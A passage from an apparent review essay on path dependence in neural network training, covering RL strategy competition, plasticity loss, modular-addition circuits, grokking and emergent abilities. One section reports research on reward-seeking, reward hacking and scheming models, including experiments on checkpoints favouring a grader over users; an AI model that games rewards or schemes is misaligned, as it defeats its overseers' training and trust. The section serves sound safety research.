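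The same equations apply when the competing strategies are internal ways of reaching an answer instead of visible actions. Geodesic modelled three such strategies: one that usually fails, one that works both in training and out of distribution, and one that works only in training. Three runs started with different mixtures of the two that work in training. The runs performed identically throughout training, but only the one that started with more of the strategy that works in both settings still did well out of distribution.

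Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a mixture of transcripts so that each model contained competing patterns, and then found similar behaviour in them. This is evidence that the mechanism can operate in a language model. But because the researchers created the competing patterns themselves, the experiment cannot show how often such patterns arise in ordinary training. A later section describes a less artificial case, in which maze-solving agents have persistent goals.

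The three-action models also give every action its own logit. In a real network, actions share weights, so strengthening one can strengthen or weaken others. Geodesic offers the models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

### Evidence from large training runs

The rule that growth depends on probability times advantage has some support from large-scale training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight language model, applies the rule to behaviours such as heavy formatting. Let π be the share of attempts that show a behaviour, and let *g* be the gap between their reward and that of other attempts, in standard deviations. Relative to the average, attempts with the behaviour have an advantage of (1 − π)*g*, and attempts without it have −π*g*. Multiplying each by how common it is and taking the difference shows that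 the behaviour's log-odds grow in proportion to

2*g*π(1 − π)

For the same reward gap, a behaviour at 50% prevalence grows about 25 times as fast as one at 1%.

Reflection fitted a single learning constant on one completed run and reused it across 318 post-training runs. A companion equation predicted how much each component of the reward would improve, and its predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. Predictions based only on pass@k, the share of problems that the starting model solved at least once in *k* attempts, correlated at 0.46. The behaviour equation also predicted whether unwanted behaviours would spread or shrink under different reward functions.

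These tests support the growth rule but not the claim that chance determines which of several equally good behaviours comes to dominate. Under Reflection's equation, a behaviour that earns the same reward as everything else the model does stays as common as it was after SFT. Geodesic's two equally good actions compete only because both earn more reward than failing does.

*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports compatible results. During RL training, each reasoning pattern's success rate stayed fairly stable, and models improved because they used the more successful patterns more often. If this holds generally, much of RL's effect comes from choosing among strategies the model already has, and a strategy's head start matters most in that kind of choice.

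### When a network becomes worse at learning

Gradient starvation occurs because the network makes few errors. A network that keeps making errors can also fail to learn from them, because earlier training has reduced its plasticity.

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) tested whether networks have critical learning periods, early phases in which a temporary defect in the data does lasting damage. They modelled their experiments on cataracts in young animals, blurring CIFAR-10 photographs by shrinking them from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again. The networks trained on blurred images for different numbers of passes through the data, but all then trained on sharp images for another 160 passes.

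If the blur lasted beyond roughly the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered. In the worst cases, its final error was about three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. A blur of fixed length did the most damage when it came early in training. Critical periods appeared even with a constant learning rate, so a declining learning rate cannot be the whole explanation.

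Temporarily turning the images upside down did little lasting harm. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. This is probably because a network trained on blurred images learns to classify by coarse features, and this interferes with later learning, while a network trained on noise learns no such strategy. However, the experiment measured accuracy and did not directly identify the strategy each network used.

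Achille and colleagues also estimated how strongly a network's outputs depended on its weights. This dependence rose quickly at the start of training and then fell, and the network was most vulnerable to the blur during the early phase. They concluded that training forms strong connections early and changes them little afterward. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) later reported critical periods in deep linear networks, which have no ReLU units, so the damage does not require the silent units discussed in the previous section.

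Loss of plasticity can also build up over many tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) turned the ImageNet photo collection into a long sequence of tasks. In each task, the network had to learn to tell two new classes apart, starting from the weights left by the previous tasks. In the team's first report of the experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The team tested the network on the task it had just practised, so the drop shows that it had become worse at learning new tasks, which is different from catastrophic forgetting of old ones.

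Many of the networks' units had stopped responding to any input, the weights had grown large, and the units' activity had become less varied. Dohare and colleagues also found a loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning when they repeatedly changed the friction under a simulated walking robot. Researchers can restore plasticity, for example by resetting little-used units, as a later section explains. However, 2,000 unrelated tasks is an extreme test, and an ordinary sequence of training stages may do less damage.

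Language models can have a milder version of the problem. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models pretrained on text and fine-tuned on Python code with models trained on the code from scratch. When code was scarce, pretraining helped as much as a large amount of extra code. When code was plentiful, some small models did better if they were trained from scratch. The researchers called this "ossification", as if pretraining had made the weights too rigid to adapt fully.

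More recent work suggests that long training can make a model fragile as well as rigid. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of a small language model, OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The paper traced this to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights did more damage after longer pretraining. Kwok and colleagues' finding that OLMo became less stable under fine-tuning is consistent with this. New learning may therefore be difficult for a heavily trained model for two different reasons. Its weights may hardly adapt, or adapting them may do too much damage to what the model already does.

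Two checkpoints with the same test score can also improve at different rates in later training. While developing Beam, Reflection rewrote the reasoning examples used in SFT to make them shorter and less formulaic. The checkpoint trained on the new examples scored the same as the old one on an internal test of conversation quality, but improved much faster under an identical RL recipe. Reflection does not explain why, and the cause could be the range of answers the model tried rather than its plasticity.

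Developers do seem to run into limits when they keep training one model. One guest on the podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) was Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on the conversation, he said that a base model eventually saturates if developers keep training it indefinitely, which is why they go back and train new ones. Another guest, Charlie O'Neill, said that RL changes the weights so little that it preserves general abilities better than SFT does but can add little new knowledge. These are practitioners' impressions, given without supporting measurements.

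### When the model produces its own training data

Plasticity loss is more likely to do harm in RL, partly because many RL methods train on targets that change during training. In temporal-difference learning, a network predicts future reward and uses its own later predictions as part of the target. In 2022, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues found that networks trained this way on tasks with frequent rewards generalised worse between situations than networks with random weights.

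In RL, the model's behaviour also determines what it trains on next, so an agent may struggle because it collects poor data or because its network learns poorly from the data it has. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) separated these two problems in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent very heavily on its first 100 steps of experience, then let it continue normally. It failed to learn its task even after gathering hundreds of thousands of new steps. In another experiment, they trained a fresh network on the experience that a struggling agent had collected. The fresh network learned well, which showed that the data was good enough and the fault lay in the struggling agent's network.

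In other cases, the data needed to learn the later strategy is missing. As *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out, a reward function can evaluate only what the model tries. If a model uses a strategy once in 1,000 attempts and training samples 16 answers to each question, the strategy will appear in only about 1.6% of those groups. Even when it appears and succeeds, GRPO won't favor it if the usual strategy already solves the question every time. GRPO measures each answer against the group's average, so when all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. The effect resembles gradient starvation, because success with the usual strategy removes the signal that could have taught another.

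Reflection had this problem when training Beam to decline factual questions it could not answer. The starting model rarely declined, so RL had almost nothing to reinforce. The company therefore first used SFT on examples, about two-thirds of which were refusals to guess. It then ran RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which favoured declining whenever the chance of being right was below one half. Confident errors fell during RL, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed roughly the same.

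### Which traits spread

A trait can be common after RL because it earned reward or because it was common to begin with. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for telling such explanations apart. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test rival explanations against measurements. The team checked it on several RL pipelines and models.

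The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, or kinds of training task. One such strategy is reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), a co-author of the framework, defines this in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* as actively reasoning about what would earn a high reward and then acting accordingly. Meinke distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model might, for example, decline to cheat because it expects the grader to notice.

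An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows why variety could matter. It sorts attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking and those that do not. If *p* is the probability of reward-seeking, *u* the average reward when the model does it and *v* the average reward when it does not, the overall average is

*R* = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*

Training can change all three numbers, each through its own logit. If we ignore constants for how easily each number changes, the logit of *p* grows at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*), and the logit of *v* grows at the rate (1 − *p*)*v*(1 − *v*). Reward-seeking therefore becomes more common only while it works better than the model's ordinary skill (*u* > *v*), and ordinary skill improves with practice.

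When *p* = 0.01, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5, reward-seeking works better, but its logit grows at only 0.003, while the logit of ordinary skill grows at about 0.25, over 80 times as fast. If ordinary skill, the early strategy, becomes equally good before reward-seeking becomes common, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading.

Now suppose the same amount of training is spread over 100 environments, and that a tendency toward reward-seeking carries over fully from each environment to the others, while ordinary skills do not carry over at all. Each ordinary skill gets a hundredth of the practice, so its logit grows at about 0.0025. Reward-seeking benefits from all the training, so its logit still grows at 0.003. This is now slightly faster than the ordinary skills, and it speeds up as reward-seeking becomes more common.

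In simulations, *Physics of RL* found that a greater variety of environments could make up for a lower starting probability. On a log-log plot, the number of environments needed against that probability formed a nearly straight line. This result depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking helps at the start and carries over at least as well as ordinary skill. The model also treats the two skills as independent and includes no penalty for the effort of reasoning about the grader. If general problem-solving skills carry over equally well, variety gives reward-seeking no special benefit.

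*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues along similar lines, without equations, that widely applicable patterns have an advantage because training reinforces them in more circumstances. But these patterns do not all benefit equally. A scheming model, which seeks reward only as a means to a long-term goal of its own, would need extra reasoning to connect the reward to that goal. If training never uses that reasoning, it might disappear, leaving only the reward-seeking.

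Evidence from trained language models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Apollo and OpenAI taught checkpoints from one RL run that their grader favored one behavior and another authority, such as their users, favored a different one. Later checkpoints acted more in line with the grader's preference. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment isolates the effect of task variety. Doing so would require RL runs that start from the same checkpoint and use the same computation but differ in how many kinds of task they include.

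## Do networks trained on the same data learn the same strategy?

To find out whether repeated runs learn different strategies, researchers need a task whose possible strategies they can describe exactly. Many use modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 5 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. The networks that learn this task are small enough to analyze in detail, and researchers can test them on every possible input.

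### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 59. Their paper, *The Clock and the Pizza*, describes two procedures that such networks can learn, Clock and Pizza. Both start by placing each number at a point on a circle. With 12 numbers, for example, each step is 30°, so 8 sits at 240° and 5 at 150°.

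Clock adds the angles. The sum of 240° and 150° is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, and 30° is the position of 1. The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so adding angles takes trigonometric formulas such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

These formulas multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that controls how much information flows from each position in the input.

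Pizza averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 240° and 150° lies in the direction 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, or 30°. The numbers 0 and 1 have the same sum, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 15°, which also doubles to 30°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which two opposite slices of the pizza contain the midpoint. Because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, the network can double an angle without multiplication, using absolute values, which pairs of ReLU units compute easily.

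The drawback is that some midpoints carry little information. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The effect shows up in the score that the network gives each candidate answer. If the two inputs have angles *x* and *y* and the candidate has angle *z*, the scores are

Clock: cos(*x* + *y* − *z*)

Pizza: |cos((*x* − *y*)/2)| · cos(*x* + *y* − *z*)

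The extra factor in Pizza is 0.71 for 8 and 5, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and 0 for 9 and 3. A Pizza network therefore favors the correct answer less strongly when the two numbers are far apart on its circle. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. One Pizza network answered every question correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%.

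Test scores cannot distinguish two networks that are always right, and there are no inputs outside the task on which to compare them. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much a network's confidence in the correct answer depended on the gap between the inputs. On their scale from 0 to 1, where a low value suggests Pizza, their two example networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. They also compared how sensitive the output was to each input's representation. These sensitivities matched almost perfectly in the first network and poorly in the second, as expected from the formulas for Pizza and Clock.

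### Design or starting weights?

Of these two example networks, the Pizza network had constant attention, which takes the same amount from each input and so cannot multiply them, while the Clock network had ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, they found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher strength. The switch is an effect of architecture, not path dependence, because the networks had different recipes.

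The evidence that starting weights affect the strategy learned is weaker. Zhong and colleagues trained very wide networks with ordinary attention and, after several tries, found one that met their criteria for Pizza. They do not say how many networks they trained or what the others learned. They also report that only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, while others used lines or more complicated curves. But those runs varied in design as well as in seed, so the seed may not explain the differences. In one run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early and then gradually disappeared, so a procedure that emerges early does not always persist.

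Other small networks provide clearer evidence that chance can determine which circuit a network learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and copying the word that followed it. Several circuits in a simplified transformer could do this, and the starting weights determined which one it learned. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, so a small change in starting weights near a boundary could lead to a different circuit. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), networks learned to match brackets, and one seed produced a different circuit from the rest. In that network, the first attention layer did the specialised work that the second layer did in the others, with comparable accuracy.

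Chance also affects which frequencies a network uses for modular addition. A circle's frequency is the number of places between consecutive numbers on it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions about the starting weights, that the frequencies within a unit keep their initial ranking throughout training. The frequency whose waves start closest to being in step ends up strongest. Two runs can therefore follow the same procedure with different frequencies.

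### One algorithm after all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two designs learn different algorithms in the first place. They start from the observation that a typical unit in the first layer after attention receives a sum of two waves:

cos(*x* + *φ*) + cos(*y* + *ψ*)

Here *x* and *y* are again the angles of the inputs, and *φ* and *ψ* are shifts that the unit learns. If the two shifts are equal, the formula becomes

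(cos *x* + cos *y*) cos *φ* − (sin *x* + sin *y*) sin *φ*

The inputs now appear only in the two sums, which are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint. Plotting the activity of many such units for all pairs of inputs gives a filled disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the units keep the two inputs separate, and the plot is a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Adding the two inputs' matching coordinates flattens the torus into the disc. Neither case produces the circle of added angles that Clock requires.

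Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including Zhong and colleagues' two, and recorded which inputs activated each unit most. In those two designs, the shifts were usually close to equal. The team also examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each, a group of units sharing a frequency formed almost the same disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. The team concludes that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Only the design that received the two inputs side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus.

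*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) makes the wider claim that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem splits a problem into smaller ones. For example, to add 8 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, you can find the sum's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The remainder for 3 leaves 1, 4, 7 and 10 as possible answers, and the remainder for 4 leaves 1, 5 and 9, so the answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

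This exact method fails for 59 because a prime number has no smaller factors to use. According to McCracken and colleagues, the network relies on approximate clues instead. Each frequency gives high scores to a band of candidates near the right answer on its circle, and only the right answer scores highly on every circle.

The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had frequencies 3, 17 and 44. On the first circle, an answer that is too large by 20 is next to the correct one, because 3 × 20 is 60, one step more than a full turn of 59. If we ignore Pizza's extra factor, this wrong answer scores 0.99 there, and the correct answer scores 1. But the wrong answer scores only 0.08 on the second circle and 0.86 on the third, so its total is 1.94, compared with 3 for the correct answer.

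McCracken and colleagues proved that randomly chosen frequencies usually suffice, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In trained networks, the number of frequencies used grew at about the same rate. This helps explain why networks trained from different seeds can use different frequencies and still give the same answers.

Whether the networks share a strategy depends on how finely you distinguish strategies. If "combine approximate clues from several circles" counts as one strategy, nearly all of them share it, including those that form a torus. Zhong and colleagues' measures make finer distinctions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that neither measure always separated the two attention designs, but their statistical table lists the difference on the sensitivity measure as "very strong". Networks with ordinary attention, trained with the same settings,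 also varied widely on these measures.

The coarse description is enough to predict the answers of intact networks, but the finer differences can matter when someone removes part of a network. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles, their Clock network still got every answer right, while their Pizza network made errors on almost 9% of inputs.

### Grokking

Modular arithmetic also made it easy to study grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In an example from *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a transformer learning division modulo 97 could solve at least 99% of its training problems after fewer than 1,000 training steps. It solved almost no new problems for tens of thousands of steps, but after about 79,000 it could solve nearly all of them. The score improved suddenly, but regular patterns had been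 forming inside the network well before then.

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared grokking with steady learning in *Grokking vs. Learning*, the study behind the physics abstract from the first section. They multiplied all the starting weights by a constant and kept the data, design and penalties the same. Large starting weights led to grokking and small ones to steady learning. This experiment tests path dependence in the broad sense.

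On addition modulo 113, both routes produced the same features, with most units specialising in a single frequency. On a scale where perfect specialisation scores about 0.5, grokked networks averaged 0.43 and steadily trained ones 0.53. In the other main task, recognising phases of a model magnet, the units in the final layer tracked the magnet's energy on both routes.

The networks differed in how compactly they encoded these features. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in each layer, a growing share at a time, and tested the accuracy of what remained. If *a* is the average accuracy over all shares from 0 to 100%, they define compressibility as

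*c* = 1 / (1 − *a*)

A network that stayed perfectly accurate until it had lost 80% of its weights, and then got everything wrong, would have *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 5, meaning it could be compressed to a fifth of its original size. On modular addition, steadily trained networks were more compressible than grokked ones, and became more compressible as the starting weights got smaller.

One network in the paper could lose 95% of its weights with a 5% drop in accuracy, and was about five times as compressible as the grokked networks. But training it required ten times the usual weight decay as well as small starting weights, so the factor of five does not isolate the effect of the route. Its specialisation score also fell by almost a factor of ten, which suggests that its features were starting to break down. With equal weight decay, the gap in compressibility was smaller but still clear.

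That gap disappeared when the researchers raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and there was no clear relationship between starting weights and compressibility in the magnet task. The route taken in training can therefore affect the representation without changing the score or the main features, but it does not always do so.

### Fine-tuned language models that read differently

In language tasks, strategies can differ in ways that change the answers. In a classic example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of a small classifier added on top and in the order of the training examples.

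All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions. They were then tested on questions where counting shared words gives the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On this type of question, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some copies used sentence structure, while others relied on word overlap.

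This is path dependence in the narrow sense, and it affects which strategy a network learns. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many low points, and that a network with weak built-in biases is equally likely to reach any of them.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss barrier, or rise in error, between the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models. On three language tasks, the models fell into distinct clusters that corresponded to different generalisation strategies, with low barriers within clusters and high barriers between them. This grouping seems harder to dismiss as random noise than a smooth spread of scores would be.

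*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reanalyzed McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. Sorting them by barriers gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their answers to the word-overlap questions. Comparisons of their internal activity, including CKA, showed that the groups differed mainly in BERT's later layers. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning changed the early layers little, so all the copies still shared most of what those layers had learned in pretraining.

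Fine-tuned models may not all vary this much, and even two closely related models can differ greatly in how repeatable their training is. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After correcting for chance in the choice of test questions, the paper estimated the real variation at 0.21 and 2.08 points, about ten times as large in the bigger model. These figures measure variation in scores, so they cannot show how many strategies the runs used.

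### The same picture, built differently

Networks can also produce the same output on every input while computing it in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's response to every input. Each internal unit's activity can also be shown as a picture.

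Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and then chose again from their altered offspring. The users had no fixed target, and many followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into a standard layered form, gave a copy new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. The copy's skull looked effectively identical to the original.

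In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the layers before the output contained an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the output. Changing some individual weights in the evolved network widened the mouth or made one eye wink, while changing a single weight in the trained network only distorted the picture.

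Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape of each half of a face, with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large models.

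They attribute the difference to the order of learning. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, so later features could build on it. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start and learned the two sides separately. Fixing this later would require merging mechanisms that already work, and the pixel errors provide little training signal for doing so.

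However, the comparison changed more than the order, because Picbreeder's algorithm also added units as it ran and people chose which pictures survived. Kumar and colleagues cite an older experiment in which the same type of evolution, given a fixed target picture and no human choices, produced much larger networks for the same images. That suggests the absence of a fixed target matters more than evolution itself, but network size is only an indirect sign of fracturing.

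The result is also weak evidence that ordinary runs differ. Gradient descent produced disorganised networks for the skull and two other pictures, and again for the skull with standard ReLU units, which looks like a consistent bias of the training method. The experiment shows that the final behaviour does not determine the representation, but not that the representation depends on chance.

Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, later found a way to change this bias. They trained a second network to compress the activity of the first, and penalised the first network when its activity was hard to compress. Gradient descent then found visibly more regular representations of a Picbreeder butterfly, without any open-ended search. On division modulo 97, adding the penalty alongside weight decay made the median run grok in about a twelfth as many training steps, counting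 only the main network's steps. A penalty can change which of several equally accurate solutions training finds, as in the two-weight model from the first section.

### Do large models have fractured representations?

Much of Kumar and colleagues' evidence on large models comes from inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

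These failures fit the hypothesis, but there are other possible explanations. A model might have one mechanism for adding and sometimes fail to apply it, or it might have seen too few examples of one kind. Replacing words is also harder than replacing numbers, because a new subject can make the verb ungrammatical. Each comparison used only about three attempts.

Better performance would not settle the question either. GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's counting error, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it could still be fractured inside, as the trained skull network is. Behaviour alone can therefore neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis.

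Studies of what happens inside models are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello using many narrow rules about particular squares, and research showing that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum of two rough values. But combining approximate clues is not necessarily a sign of disorder. Networks for modular addition also do it, and McCracken and colleagues regard that as a single coherent algorithm.

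Gradient descent sometimes produces order rather than a patchwork, as the regular patterns in grokked networks show. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes another kind of order, in which a network represents independent parts of its data in separate, perpendicular directions. Representing ten independent parts jointly, with three dimensions each, would take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, dimensions, while keeping them separate takes only 20. Such a representation would avoid entanglement between the parts, though a model could still have several redundant mechanisms for one skill.

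A more direct test would be to find the components a model uses to add pencils, disable them, and check whether it can still add chickens. If it can, the model has more than one mechanism for the same sum. Repeating the test on models from several training runs would show whether the separate mechanisms come from the training method or from the history of one run.

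## Why do some training runs gain an ability that identical runs lack?

Most of the networks in the previous section could do their task but differed in how they did it. Runs of the same recipe can also differ in whether they gain an ability at all. Researchers first encountered this in language models as a question about size, because some abilities seem to be missing from small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. If chance affects which runs gain an ability, comparing one model at each size can make a gradual change look sudden.

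### A real threshold or an effect of scoring?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion.

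Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has *L* tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the expected score is

*p*ᴸ

For a five-token answer, increasing *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 59%. The average number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *p*), falls steadily over the same range, from 2.5 to 0.5.

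When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jump in performance between small and large models became a smooth improvement. They also tested the models on more problems and found that the small ones sometimes answered correctly, but too rarely for a short test to detect. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

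Scoring does not seem to explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. Performance on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared under continuous scores, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

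These comparisons mostly used one run at each size, so they could not show whether another run of the same size would have given the same result. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends comparing seeds as well as sizes, which helps to distinguish a scoring effect from a real change in what the model computes.

### Size changes the odds

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) offers a third account, based on many runs at each model size. On some tasks, runs of the same recipe fall into two groups, one that succeeds and one that fails. Increasing the model's size changes the odds that a run succeeds.

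Suppose successful runs score 95 and failed runs score 20. If a share *p* of runs succeeds, the average score is 20 + 75*p*. Raising *p* from 10% to 90% lifts the average smoothly from 27.5 to 87.5, even though every run scores either 20 or 95.

Suppose a laboratory trains one model at each of five sizes, where the chances of success are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. In about 57% of such series, the score jumps once from 20 to 95 and stays there, though the jump can come at any of the four steps. In another 41%, a larger model fails after a smaller one succeeded. A laboratory that trained many models at each size and reported the median would also see a jump, at the point where success becomes more likely than failure. Only the average or the full spread of results would show that the chance of success rises gradually.

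Repeating a training run a few times may not be enough to reveal an ability. If one run in ten succeeds at a given model size, five runs will all fail 59% of the time, and researchers might conclude that models of that size cannot learn the task.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether training runs split into two groups in length generalisation, the ability to handle longer inputs than those in training. They trained small transformers either to count from one given number to another, such as from 5 to 9, or to add long numbers. They trained 250 models at each size for counting and 200 at each size for addition. At intermediate sizes, the addition runs split clearly into successes and failures. All-or-nothing scoring cannot have created this split, because it remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with continuous measures, such as the lowest probability the model gave to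 any correct token in the answer.

In the counting task, the average score of four-layer models first fell and then rose as the models were made wider. But among the runs that scored at least 50%, wider models always did better. The dip came entirely from a change in how many runs succeeded.

Some changes in the odds were abrupt. Every one-layer counting model, whatever its width, failed on sequences of length 60 despite near-perfect results at length 30. With two layers, only about a quarter of runs failed. Zhao and colleagues accept that a task can require a minimum capacity and that the split into two groups can begin abruptly at that point. Their account therefore allows for real thresholds, but a threshold may mark the size at which success becomes possible rather than likely.

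They also tested small versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. After resetting the last layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter version to random weights, they continued training it on data with varying proportions of MMLU questions, using 20 seeds for each mixture. The runs' MMLU scores again formed clusters, while their ordinary text-prediction loss formed a single smooth peak. Among the weaker models, a continuous score revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden, the opposite of what one would expect from the scoring explanation. But these models were already pretrained, and the researchers deliberately added the exam questions to their training data. The experiment shows that such a split can occur in a real language model, but not how often ordinary pretraining produces one.

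### Two rules for forming a question

A failed run may have learned a different strategy that works equally well on the training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied this with models that turn statements into questions. The sentence "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. Two rules give this result. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helper such as "does"), and the sentence-structure rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

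Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the structure rule correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the word-order rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All the questions in training fitted both rules. Qin and colleagues then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules produce different questions. A model scores 100% if it always uses the structure rule and 0% if it always uses the word-order rule.

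The training data also contained statements that the model only had to copy. These did not directly show how to form a question, but they affected which rule the model learned. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here." Others were right-branching, with any extra clause at the end. In a right-branching sentence, a model can often predict the verb from the words just before it. In a centre-embedded sentence, it has to keep track of which subject belongs to which verb, and representing the sentence's structure makes that easier.

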